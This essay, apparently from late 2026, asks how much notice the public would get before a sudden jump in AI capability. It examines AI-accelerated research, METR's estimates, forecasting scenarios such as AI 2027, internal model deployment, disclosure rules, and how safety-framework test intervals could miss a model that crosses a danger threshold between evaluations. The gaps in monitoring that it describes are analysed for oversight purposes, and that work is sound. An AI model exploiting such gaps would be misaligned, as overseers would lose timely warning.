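People did the research behind AlphaGo, the first reasoning models and the Olympiad golds at a human pace, using ideas that outsiders could read about. A future jump could come with less notice if AI did so much of the research that a year's work took only months, or if a small group found a new method that looked unimportant until it was nearly finished.

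### The arithmetic of faster research

Suppose a certain sign appears one year of research before a jump, at today's pace. If research speeds up to four times today's pace and stays there, outsiders get three months' notice. If the pace instead starts at today's level and doubles every *d* months, the work done in *T* months, counted in months of work at today's pace, is

(*d* / ln 2) × (2^(*T*/*d*) − 1).

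With *d* = 6, this reaches 12 when *T* is about 7.5 months.

| Pace of research | Time to do a year's work at today's pace |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 12 months |
| Doubles every 12 months | 9.1 months |
| Doubles every 6 months | 7.5 months |
| Doubles every 3 months | 5.7 months |
| Twice today's pace throughout | 6 months |
| Four times today's pace throughout | 3 months |

If the pace of research doubles every six months, the first year's worth of research, measured at the starting pace, takes 7.5 months, and the next year's worth takes only four. So the same sign gives less notice the longer the acceleration has been under way.

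Governments would not speed up to match. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) imagines the twentieth century running ten times as fast, so that the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, thought a one-day deadline would have led to a much riskier choice.

### How much AI research does AI already do?

Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Even if the ratings are accurate, Claude's share of the progress may be smaller than its share of the work, because people tend to hand over the easiest tasks first.

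OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) has similar figures. By mid-August, OpenAI's researchers were getting 3.1 eight-hour days of work from agents for every day that a person worked. Before June, agents had done less work than people. But somebody had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and agents did very little high-level planning. OpenAI expects overall progress to be slower than these measures suggest.

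Hours of work are a poor measure of its quality. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested whether models choose experiments well, using eight research problems they wrote in areas such as selecting training data and fine-tuning models. The model under test describes an experiment, a separate coding agent runs it on a single graphics processor, and the model reads the report and designs the next experiment. The model can use up to 40 hours of processor time. They also recruited 24 experts, who worked with the same coding agent under the same limits, and used the best human attempt at each problem as the baseline.

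Each model's score was the processor time the expert needed to reach a given result divided by the processor time the model needed. A model that took 20 hours to match an expert's 40-hour result would score 2. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37, and an average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The best models' scores had doubled about every three months since December 2025, and every 14 months before that.

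Extending that line would ignore another result in the same study. Jaffe and Sherburn also compared how good the final solutions were, regardless of how long they took, and found that this measure had doubled about every 14.6 months throughout, with no acceleration. The newest models were reaching good results much sooner, but the quality of their final results was improving at the old rate. Among 540 submissions from models, Jaffe and Sherburn found none with a component that was missing from the published literature. The experts invented nothing either, so 40 hours may be too short for invention.

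The problems also came with a quick and accurate score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four of them, Claude Opus 5.0's score fell from 1.12 to 0.54. Four problems are too few to rule out chance, but the drop fits what Epoch AI found when it gave models its own messier work.

Models look much weaker at deciding which research is worth doing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked them to pick the better AI safety research proposal in each of 92 pairs. Researchers had confidently given the two proposals in each pair clearly different scores. Claude Fable 5, the best model, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, while Baig and colleagues estimated that another researcher would agree 77% of the time. Guessing would usually score between 40% and 60%, so even Fable 5's result was hard to distinguish from chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored close to 50%,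 although both were among the strongest models on general tests of agents.

The right answers in TASTE are opinions, however, since nobody had carried out the proposals. Before they discussed their disagreements, the researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time. Anthropic has tried a test closer to daily work, which takes difficult moments from real research sessions and checks whether Claude can choose a better next step than the person did. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude's success rate rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026. People may choose worse than usual at difficult moments, so these results don't show that Claude has better judgement in general.

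### Is research going faster as a result?

METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. From that work, they estimated that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). At that rate, a sign that used to give a year's notice would give a little over six months.

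The estimate is fragile. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models, which would leave about eight and a half months. METR also guesses that AI accounts for roughly 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. Outsiders can't check that guess because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Globaia adds that METR judged AI to be mainly helping researchers and not yet able to make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training by itself.

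It also took a long time to establish that the pace had changed. In spring 2026, Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasting, concluded in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that it was too early to tell. METR published its answer in November, about 13 months after the faster period began. A year's notice can therefore run out before anyone confirms that the pace has changed.

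Anthropic also had trouble telling how much AI was speeding up its research. In August it said publicly that the speedup had not yet reached a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic put its central estimate just under two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that document. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

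### Why ten times the work is not ten times the progress

If coding takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it eight times as fast, the whole job becomes only about 1.8 times as fast, since 1 / (½ + ½/8) ≈ 1.8. Even instant coding would only double the speed, because the other half of the job would take as long as before. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. The Decoder reports that at Anthropic, where Claude writes most of the code, human code review has become the bottleneck.

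Experiments also limit progress. A researcher who thinks ten times as fast still needs processors for a training run and has to wait for it to finish. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) works backwards from METR's result to show how much difference this makes.

She starts from a doubling in the overall pace. AI models improve partly because companies use more computing power and partly because researchers find better methods. If each contributed half of past progress and only the methods sped up, methods would have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra allows for a range of two to three. She then assumes that researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter equally in finding new methods, so that

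rate of new methods ∝ √(labour × computing power).

If computing power kept growing as before, labour would have to rise by the square of the speed-up, or four- to ninefold. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises her estimate to roughly tenfold.

So a tenfold gain in labour might only double the pace of progress. On the same assumptions, and ignoring that easy ideas run out, a hundredfold gain would make methods improve ten times as fast and overall progress 5.5 times as fast. A year of progress would then take a little over two months. These bottlenecks greatly weaken the effect of AI labour, but the notice could still be far shorter than a year.

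Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold gain, close to her tenfold estimate. But in a May review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR (2026) argued that such surveys provide little evidence, partly because people find it hard to judge how much AI has helped them. METR also criticised that report for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

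Waiting for experiments doesn't guarantee much notice either. An OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem only eight days after the company started training it.

### Could the acceleration feed itself?

Faster research produces better AI, which could make research faster still. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out when this loop would keep accelerating even if a company added no people or computing power. They express each link as an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing when another rises by 1%. The acceleration sustains itself if

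*a* + *bc* > 1.

Here *c* is the effect of better methods on AI's capability, *b* is the effect of greater capability on the rate at which researchers improve methods, and *a* is the direct effect of past improvements on that rate. In most industries *a* is well below 1, because ideas get harder to find. If *a* were 0.6, AI's contribution, *bc*, would have to exceed 0.4 to bring *a* + *bc* above 1.

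Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the condition holds if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. They put the actual figure at about 9%, based on the gains that engineers report. Before the recent acceleration, the best models gained roughly 15 points a year. Over 15 points, 9% a point compounds to a 3.6-fold increase in productivity, and 15% a point to an eightfold increase. By this estimate the loop was not self-sustaining in September 2026, but the gain per point had been rising, and they do not rule out that it will soon be high enough.

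They left out gains from choosing better experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn estimate those gains at about 15% a point on their own problems. They calculate that in a fully automated laboratory, gains of this size would make the loop self-sustaining across most of the range of assumptions that Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible. If a third of research spending still went to people, the loop would be self-sustaining only in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments took more than about 30% of spending. The outcome therefore depends heavily on the tasks that AI can't yet take over, and choosing what to study looks like one of them.

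The notice could shrink even without a self-sustaining loop in which AI keeps speeding up AI research. If AI doubled the pace of research once and never raised it again, a year's notice would still fall to six months. Cotra's more alarming calculation, that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, assumes that the acceleration compounds. Lorica reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, which is weaker than predicting that the acceleration will continue.

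### A new method with almost no notice

Byrnes agrees that fundamental problems still block artificial general intelligence, but he expects little or no notice once somebody finds the simple core of intelligence that he thinks language models lack.

Byrnes's main evidence in *Foom & Doom 1* is the human brain. The cortex consists of about 100 million similar units, and its design has to fit in the genome, so he infers that its learning method can't be very complicated. People invented farming, computers and rockets without any change to that design. Nobody knows how the learning method works, so he concludes that a far better learning algorithm has yet to be discovered.

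He then argues that it would need very little computing power. He guesses that a single consumer graphics card could train a system to human level, using a thousandth of the computing power that developers used for language models in 2022. Training might take a couple of weeks. Tens of thousands of groups could then attempt it, and nobody could see it coming by watching for new data centres.

The argument for short notice depends on how such a system would learn. Language models became useful early because imitating human writing quickly gave them a great deal of human knowledge. Byrnes expects a brain-like system to have to work things out for itself, as AlphaGo Zero did when it learned Go without studying human games. Its early versions would be far worse than language models at everything people care about, so few people would pay attention. He thinks that by the time such a system could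 do intellectual work that language models can't, it would already have nearly everything it needed for superintelligence. AlphaGo Zero started with random play and, after 36 hours of training, could beat the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol.

If he is right, better language models would shorten the notice, because a new method would have to do more before it impressed anyone. He also expects the developers to still be testing and exploring when superintelligence arrives, so there might be no product for the public to see.

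One reason to doubt this is that new methods tend to start out worse than mature ones and improve in stages. Neural networks played Go badly for two decades before they played it well, and AlphaGo Zero came 19 months after the match with Lee. Another reason is that evolution built the brain through small changes, each of which had to be useful or at least harmless, so partial versions of the brain's method probably do something useful too. Byrnes can reply that a machine copied piece by piece, unlike an evolved one, may not work until the last part is in place.

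A new method would probably also need scaling. The first working version of an algorithm is seldom efficient, and companies with enormous data centres could run an inefficient version long before anyone could run an efficient one on a graphics card. The first system would then be large, expensive and rather disappointing. Developers might also combine part of the new method with a language model, so its benefits would appear gradually, though Byrnes doubts that any part would be much use without the rest.

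Imitators would provide another signal. Ten weeks after OpenAI released o1, DeepSeek showed a comparable model, and specialists noticed Google's HOPE design as soon as it was published. If a small group published an early result that clearly beat language models at something, many others would try to reproduce it. But their work could also make AGI arrive sooner, especially if experiments were cheap.

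Byrnes admits that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies where people stand to make a lot of money. His argument shows that very short notice is possible, but not that it is likely.

### The case for gradual change

In the best-known definition of a slow takeoff, which Christiano gave in 2018, world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year. At the recent rate of around 3%, doubling takes more than 20 years.

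He argued that before anyone builds an AI that transforms the economy, somebody will build a slightly worse one that changes it a little less. People would have strong reasons to use it. "Slow" here means that the effects arrive in stages, not that they are small or far away.

Since no four-year doubling was under way in 2026, Christiano's condition would put the first one-year doubling no earlier than about the end of 2030 and would give years of obvious notice. But output depends on how widely people use AI, so it can lag behind what AI can do. If a laboratory built an AI in 2027 that could do all cognitive work, world output might hardly move for a year or two while businesses adopted it. The condition is therefore much more reassuring about sudden economic change than about a sudden jump in capability.

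AI Impacts, a research group that Grace co-founded, looked for jumps in the history of technology. In 2020 it reported ten events that each clearly produced more than a century of progress at the previous rate, on at least one measure, and 53 smaller or less certain ones. The ten include the first nuclear weapons, the first transatlantic telegraph cable and the *Great Eastern*, a steamship far larger than any before it. These cases show that large jumps are possible, but the researchers went looking for likely jumps, so the counts don't measure how often an ordinary technology has one.

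A jump on a graph can still come with plenty of notice. Anyone in London could watch the *Great Eastern* under construction for years, and the telegraph company had already tried and failed to lay a cable in 1857. Superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance when cold enough, are a more worrying example. The record temperature had been stuck at 23 degrees above absolute zero since 1973. In September 1986, two IBM researchers published evidence of superconductivity at around 35 degrees in a new class of materials. Experiments were cheap, many other groups rushed to try related compounds, and within about six months one had reached 93 degrees.

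### "AI 2027" and its revisions

*AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo and four co-writers published in April 2025, is the most detailed scenario of a short but visible approach. It follows a fictional company whose AI agents take over more and more of its research. With their help, the company finds better methods twice as fast by late 2026, three times as fast in January 2027 and four times as fast in March, when it has an AI that outperforms its best programmers. By September the agents are making a year's progress every week, and superintelligence arrives around the end of the year.

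When Kokotajlo published the scenario, his median was already later than the scenario's date. In December 2025 the group released a new model that put full automation of coding several years later than its first forecasts. Jaffe and Sherburn ran that model with the settings Kokotajlo chose in August 2026 and got a median date of mid-2030 for superintelligence, with a 46% chance before 2030. When they replaced his assumption about how fast AI's research judgement improves with their own measurement, the median moved to late 2028 and the chance before 2030 rose to 69%. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that judgement in real laboratories and in choosing problems, which their test didn't measure, improves as fast as the judgement they tested.

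The group's forecasts thus moved later, while one of the scenario's intermediate steps arrived early. Mowshowitz puts METR's finding of a doubled pace several months ahead of the scenario's schedule. This somewhat supports the scenario's mechanism, but whether further doublings follow quickly matters more. In the scenario they come within months, because the agents also become good at judging what to research. Models' results on TASTE show little sign of that ability so far.

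These accounts imply different things about what an outsider could see a year before a jump.

| Account | What should be visible a year before | State at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI speeds up its own research, as in *AI 2027* | AI doing much of the work in leading laboratories, and capability indices rising faster than before | Present, though the size of the acceleration is uncertain |
| A brain-like method, as Byrnes expects | At most, obscure papers and small demonstrations | Impossible to judge, since such papers always exist |
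| Christiano's slow takeoff | World output growing several times as fast as usual before it doubles in a year | Absent |
| A jump like the one in superconductors | Possibly nothing, then a striking partial result about six months before | Impossible to judge, since the partial result may not have appeared yet |

Ordinary economic growth is good evidence against a one-year doubling of world output in 2027, but it is little help in predicting whether AI will be able to do most cognitive work by then. The speed of AI research is a better sign, but in *AI 2027* that speed doubles only about a year before superintelligence. Someone who finds that scenario plausible can't count on any later public milestone to give a year's notice.

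## Who would see the signs first?

The staff of an AI company can test a new model before outsiders know it exists, so they may have a year's notice of a jump in ability while the public has much less. Suppose a sign appears in the company's tests twelve months before the jump, and the company publishes it seven months later. Outsiders then have five months' notice. If the company also waits seven months to announce the jump, the two announcements will be twelve months apart, but the company will already have had the new ability for seven months when the public learns of it.

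### How long models stay inside the company

Nobody keeps a complete record of these delays, and the dates that companies and reporters have given don't all measure the same thing.

| Model | When the developer had it | What the public got, and when | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | End of pretraining, August 2022 | The model, March 2023 | About 7 months |
| o1 | An early form by November 2023, according to press reports | The model, September 2024 | About 10 months |
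| OpenAI's Olympiad model | July 2025 | The result, July 2025 | Less than a month |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Internal use from early 2026 | Test results, early 2026 | About a month |
| OpenAI's Navier–Stokes model | Start of training, 28 August 2026 | The result, 8 September 2026 | 11 days |

The delays for GPT-4, o1 and Mythos Preview come from Buck's post *How useful is the information you get*, on the blog of the AI safety group Redwood Research. The figure for o1 may be too high, because the Q* system in the press reports could have been a forerunner that OpenAI still had to turn into a product. The dates for Claude 3.5 Sonnet are even vaguer. Amodei wrote in January 2025 that Anthropic had trained it 9 to 12 months earlier, which implies a delay of 2 to 5 months if he meant the version released in June 2024, or 6 to 9 months if he meant the October version.

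The recent delays look short mainly because they end when a company publishes a result, not when it releases a product. OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, but Delaney and Acharya (2025) noted in *The Hidden AI Frontier* that the model with the gold-medal score would not come out for months. Anthropic published Mythos Preview's test results with no plan to release the model generally. Outsiders can learn from a published result that an ability exists, but they can't check how general it is, which was Marcus's complaint about OpenAI's batch of proofs. Some models may never leave the company, as *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) points out, and the public may learn of them only through their work, such as the 3SUM proof.

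Buck guesses that working at a leading AI company would be as useful to him as seeing two and a half months into the future. The median answer from company staff he asked was similar. He already hears rumours and talks to researchers at these companies, so most people are further behind than he is. But his estimate covers everything that would help make AI go well, including how companies train models to behave and how far to trust the people in charge. He thought insiders' lead on capabilities alone had become small, because companies usually released models soon after testing them. Staff also know little about rival companies, and DeepSeek's V3 model surprised many of them.

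Outside evaluators often see a model before the public does. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen collected figures for how long before release they get access. Many companies never disclosed a figure, and Claude Opus 4.6 did the research with only spot checks by a person, so there is still no reliable estimate of how long evaluators typically get or how that is changing.

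### Why companies release models or keep them

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger asked 25 researchers in August and September 2025 what companies would do with a model that could speed up AI research. The table shows how many interviews included each reason.

| Reason to keep the model internal | Interviews | Reason to release it | Interviews |
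|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals could use it to catch up | 12 | The company needs revenue and investment | 10 |
| Limited computing power is worth more in research | 10 | The government may step in | 7 |
| Others could copy or misuse it | 6 | The company's business model or culture favours openness | 6 |
| | | Customers know fields that the company doesn't | 4 |
| | | Secrets get out anyway | 3 |

One former company researcher guessed that $100,000 of computing power might be worth $1 million in researchers' salaries. If so, a company would lose by selling that computing power to customers for less than $1 million. A startup founder thought people overrated the chance of secrecy, because laboratories "need to raise another $20 billion every year". A company can also keep its largest model to itself and use it to train a smaller, cheaper one for customers, in which case the public would see a weakened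 version of any warning sign.

Competition has probably shortened release delays since GPT-4. Buck doubts that OpenAI could now hold back a leading model for seven months and stay competitive. But he expects the pressure to ease if one company gets well ahead, perhaps because its AI is speeding up its research.

Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, thinks this will happen by default. To release a model, a company has to build safeguards, do legal work, make arrangements with cloud providers and train the model for tasks such as designing slides. Little of this helps its own research. He also thinks the leading company would expect to earn far more by reaching superintelligence first than by selling its current models for a little longer. When progress is faster, the same delay leaves public models further behind internal ones. If the best models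 gain 15 points a year on Epoch AI's index, a four-month delay creates a 5-point gap, and at 30 points a year the gap is 10 points.

This is an argument from incentives, and some incentives still favour release. Anthropic, for example, now has stock market investors who expect revenue.

Safety has become another reason to delay releases. More than two dozen sources told Mills (2026), for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that people there were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. OpenAI said that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Mills's sources were anonymous and her article includes no measurements of the gap between unreleased and public models, but the mathematical results from unreleased models make a large gap plausible.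 If companies hold back the models that worry them most, the strongest signs will take the longest to reach the public.

### What would change researchers' minds

According to the abstract of Field and colleagues' paper, 17 of the 25 researchers expected companies or governments to increasingly keep models with advanced coding or research skills for themselves. A chart in the same paper shows weaker agreement. Of the 20 researchers who gave a clear answer, ten expected companies to keep such models internal, four expected public release, and six thought it would depend on the circumstances. The abstract's figure may come from a looser reading of the same interviews.

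Neither count is a good estimate of what AI researchers in general believe, so the study is more useful for the reasons participants gave. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and only 25 (14%) took part. They found ten of the 25 through personal contacts and recommendations, and most of the others through papers or workshops on related subjects. Only seven worked at a leading AI company at the time. One person identified the themes in the interviews, with nobody else checking them, and Claude sorted the answers for the charts.

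In 22 of the interviews, researchers discussed milestones or evidence that would change their minds about how AI would speed up its own development. Some of these signs would be much easier for outsiders to see than others.

| Milestone | Who could see it first | State at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI completes software tasks that take a person 40 hours | The developer, then outside testers | METR measured at least 16 hours in May, near the limit of its test |
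| AI makes researchers ten times as productive | The developer | Anthropic's staff informally report more, but METR gives such surveys little weight |
| AI gets better at judging research ideas | Anyone with access to the model | Best model hard to distinguish from chance on TASTE |
| Companies use their most advanced systems only internally | The developer; outsiders may notice only that releases have stopped | Partly true |

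Other suggestions were an AI that trains a model with 7 billion weights almost unaided, one that writes 10,000 lines of code without an error, and one whose workings people can no longer understand.

The 40-hour milestone shows how useful a public measure can be. A company researcher assumed that the task horizon would double every four months and thought 40 hours might be five doublings away, around spring 2027. At that rate, the horizon would have grown from GPT-5's roughly 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025 to about 11 hours by May 2026, but Mythos Preview was already well past that. The public could follow this only because METR had access to the models.

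Productivity inside the companies is a more direct sign, but outsiders have to rely on what the companies tell them. A forecasting researcher suggested treating secrecy as a sign, because a company that kept its best systems for its own research might be starting a rapid acceleration. But the company might also be holding a model back because it was unsafe or too expensive to run, so this sign would often be a false alarm.

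### A discovery the government heard about first

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI about weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Researchers at each company had found them separately "in recent months" while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies promptly told the US government and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. On 2 December, the government referred to the discoveries in an announcement urging a faster move to newer encryption standards, which don't have these weaknesses. The companies' statement said there was no immediate threat to the public.

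The warnings that reached the public were confusing as well as late. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of conflicting warnings that rattled markets before the companies and officials coordinated their statements.

Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. Publishing the methods could help attackers, and warning defenders first is normal practice in computer security. But without the dates, outsiders can't tell how long the models had this ability before anyone announced it.

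The government learned of the weaknesses before the public did, but only after the models had helped find them. That gave it time to deal with the consequences, but not advance notice that AI was about to become capable of this. The companies have not said whether they expected it. Two companies made similar discoveries at about the same time, so a third may soon do the same, and secrecy may not protect the public for long.

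### Which rules create early notice

The US government has also asked companies to give it up to 30 days to assess their most advanced models before release, under an executive order reported in June 2026 (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). The arrangement is voluntary, and OpenAI agreed to comply (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release*). The White House finalised a testing framework in August but kept it from the public (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). In mid-October it was still unclear which models the framework covered (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). A review that starts 30 days before release gives officials at most a month's lead over the public, and may give them none if the company never releases the model.

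In September, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). These measures could help someone outside the research team notice a jump in AI capability, but that person would not have to tell the public.

State laws and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI deal with internal use more directly.

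| Rule | Internal use | Forecasts of future capability | Reports after a serious incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers send the state summaries of their risk assessments, normally every three months | Not required | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Developers make private reports | Not required | Within 72 hours |
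| EU code of practice, published in 2025 | Reports on each model describe its use in developing other models | Estimates of when the developer will reach the next level of risk | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

So none of the three relies only on reports after an incident. But the California summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, so officials may know about an internal model that is unknown to the public. The summaries also concern catastrophic risk, which the law defines by harms such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. An AI that could do most office work might be a huge advance without posing such a risk.

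Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, criticize the California law and the EU code for not specifying what developers should disclose about internal use. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) adds that the boundary between exempt research and regulated deployment is unclear. Rules designed for product releases also fit poorly with a system that a company keeps changing while its staff use it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) says it is unclear whether companies test internal models as thoroughly as the ones they release.

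The EU code comes closest to requiring advance notice. Developers who sign it divide serious risks into levels and estimate when they will have a model above the highest level they have reached. They can give a range of dates or a set of probabilities, and they must explain their assumptions. These estimates could be as wrong as past forecasts, but regulators could check them later. The code is voluntary, though, and the public may see only a summary.

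Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers report how their internal models score on tests of AI research at every major update, or every 90 days if that comes sooner. They would also like companies to report what share of the computing power they use to run models goes to internal ones. A sharp rise in that share might be a sign that AI is taking over more of the research, even if the company revealed nothing about the model. But publishing this information could push rivals to speed up, so they would give the details to regulators and auditors and only summaries to the public.

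In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants legislation to require embedded evaluators, outsiders with access like an employee's. Anthropic has begun working with some. These evaluators should see warning signs almost as early as the staff do, but the public still depends on what they can publish. METR's report on Anthropic, for example, was heavily redacted.

Amodei has also proposed a waiting period, initially of 60 to 90 days, before a company can use a new model to help build a better one. Patel would require the company to release the model publicly for at least 90 days first. His version would guarantee some notice, because everyone could examine each model before it helped build the next. But it would not guarantee a year's notice. If a new generation followed every 90 days, a sign would have to appear about four generations before the jump.

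### How much time a safety margin buys

Developers' safety frameworks are meant to give warning before a model becomes dangerous. A company chooses a danger level, such as the ability to automate the company's research, and sets an alert threshold some way below it. It then tests its models at intervals, hoping to detect when one has passed the alert threshold but not yet reached the danger level.

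The first versions of these frameworks set the intervals between tests partly by effective computing power, which counts better methods as well as more hardware. In 2023, OpenAI planned to test whenever this more than doubled, and Anthropic planned to test at every fourfold increase. In 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test at every sixfold increase. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also planned tests every three months to catch improvements made after pretraining. All three companies have since revised their frameworks.

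An alert threshold helps only if the gap between it and the danger level is larger than the progress made between tests. Suppose models need six months to cross that gap at today's pace, and the company tests every three months. In the worst case, a model passes the alert threshold just after a test, and the company finds out three months later, with three months left before models reach the danger level.

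| Pace of progress | Time to cross the gap | Least notice with tests every three months |
|---|---|---|
| Today's | 6 months | 3 months |
| 1.5 times as fast | 4 months | 1 month |
| 1.9 times as fast | 3.2 months | About 5 days |
| Twice as fast | 3 months | None |
| Four times as fast | 1.5 months | None |

So doubling the pace removes the guaranteed notice instead of just halving it. At four times the pace, a model would have about an even chance of passing the danger level before any test caught it. METR's estimate for Anthropic was 1.9 times the old pace, so a margin a company chose before the speed-up could already be too small. The company could test more often or lower the alert threshold, but a lower threshold would produce more false alarms.

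Setting test intervals by effective computing power makes tests more frequent as progress speeds up, but each margin still lasts less time. A fourfold margin lasts almost seven months if effective computing power grows twelvefold a year, and a little over three months if the pace doubles.

People also have to agree that a model has reached the threshold, as METR's doubts about Anthropic's July models showed. Such doubts are hard to avoid, according to one researcher interviewed by Field and colleagues, because a precise threshold, such as a benchmark score, is easy to check but may have little to do with the danger, while one like "autonomous self-improvement" describes the danger but is hard to measure. Five of the 25 interviewed clearly preferred openness about what is happening inside companies to fixed limits.

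The developer gets all of this notice first. If it then reports its findings quarterly, the government may wait up to three more months. In the example, that delay would use up all the guaranteed notice, even at today's pace.
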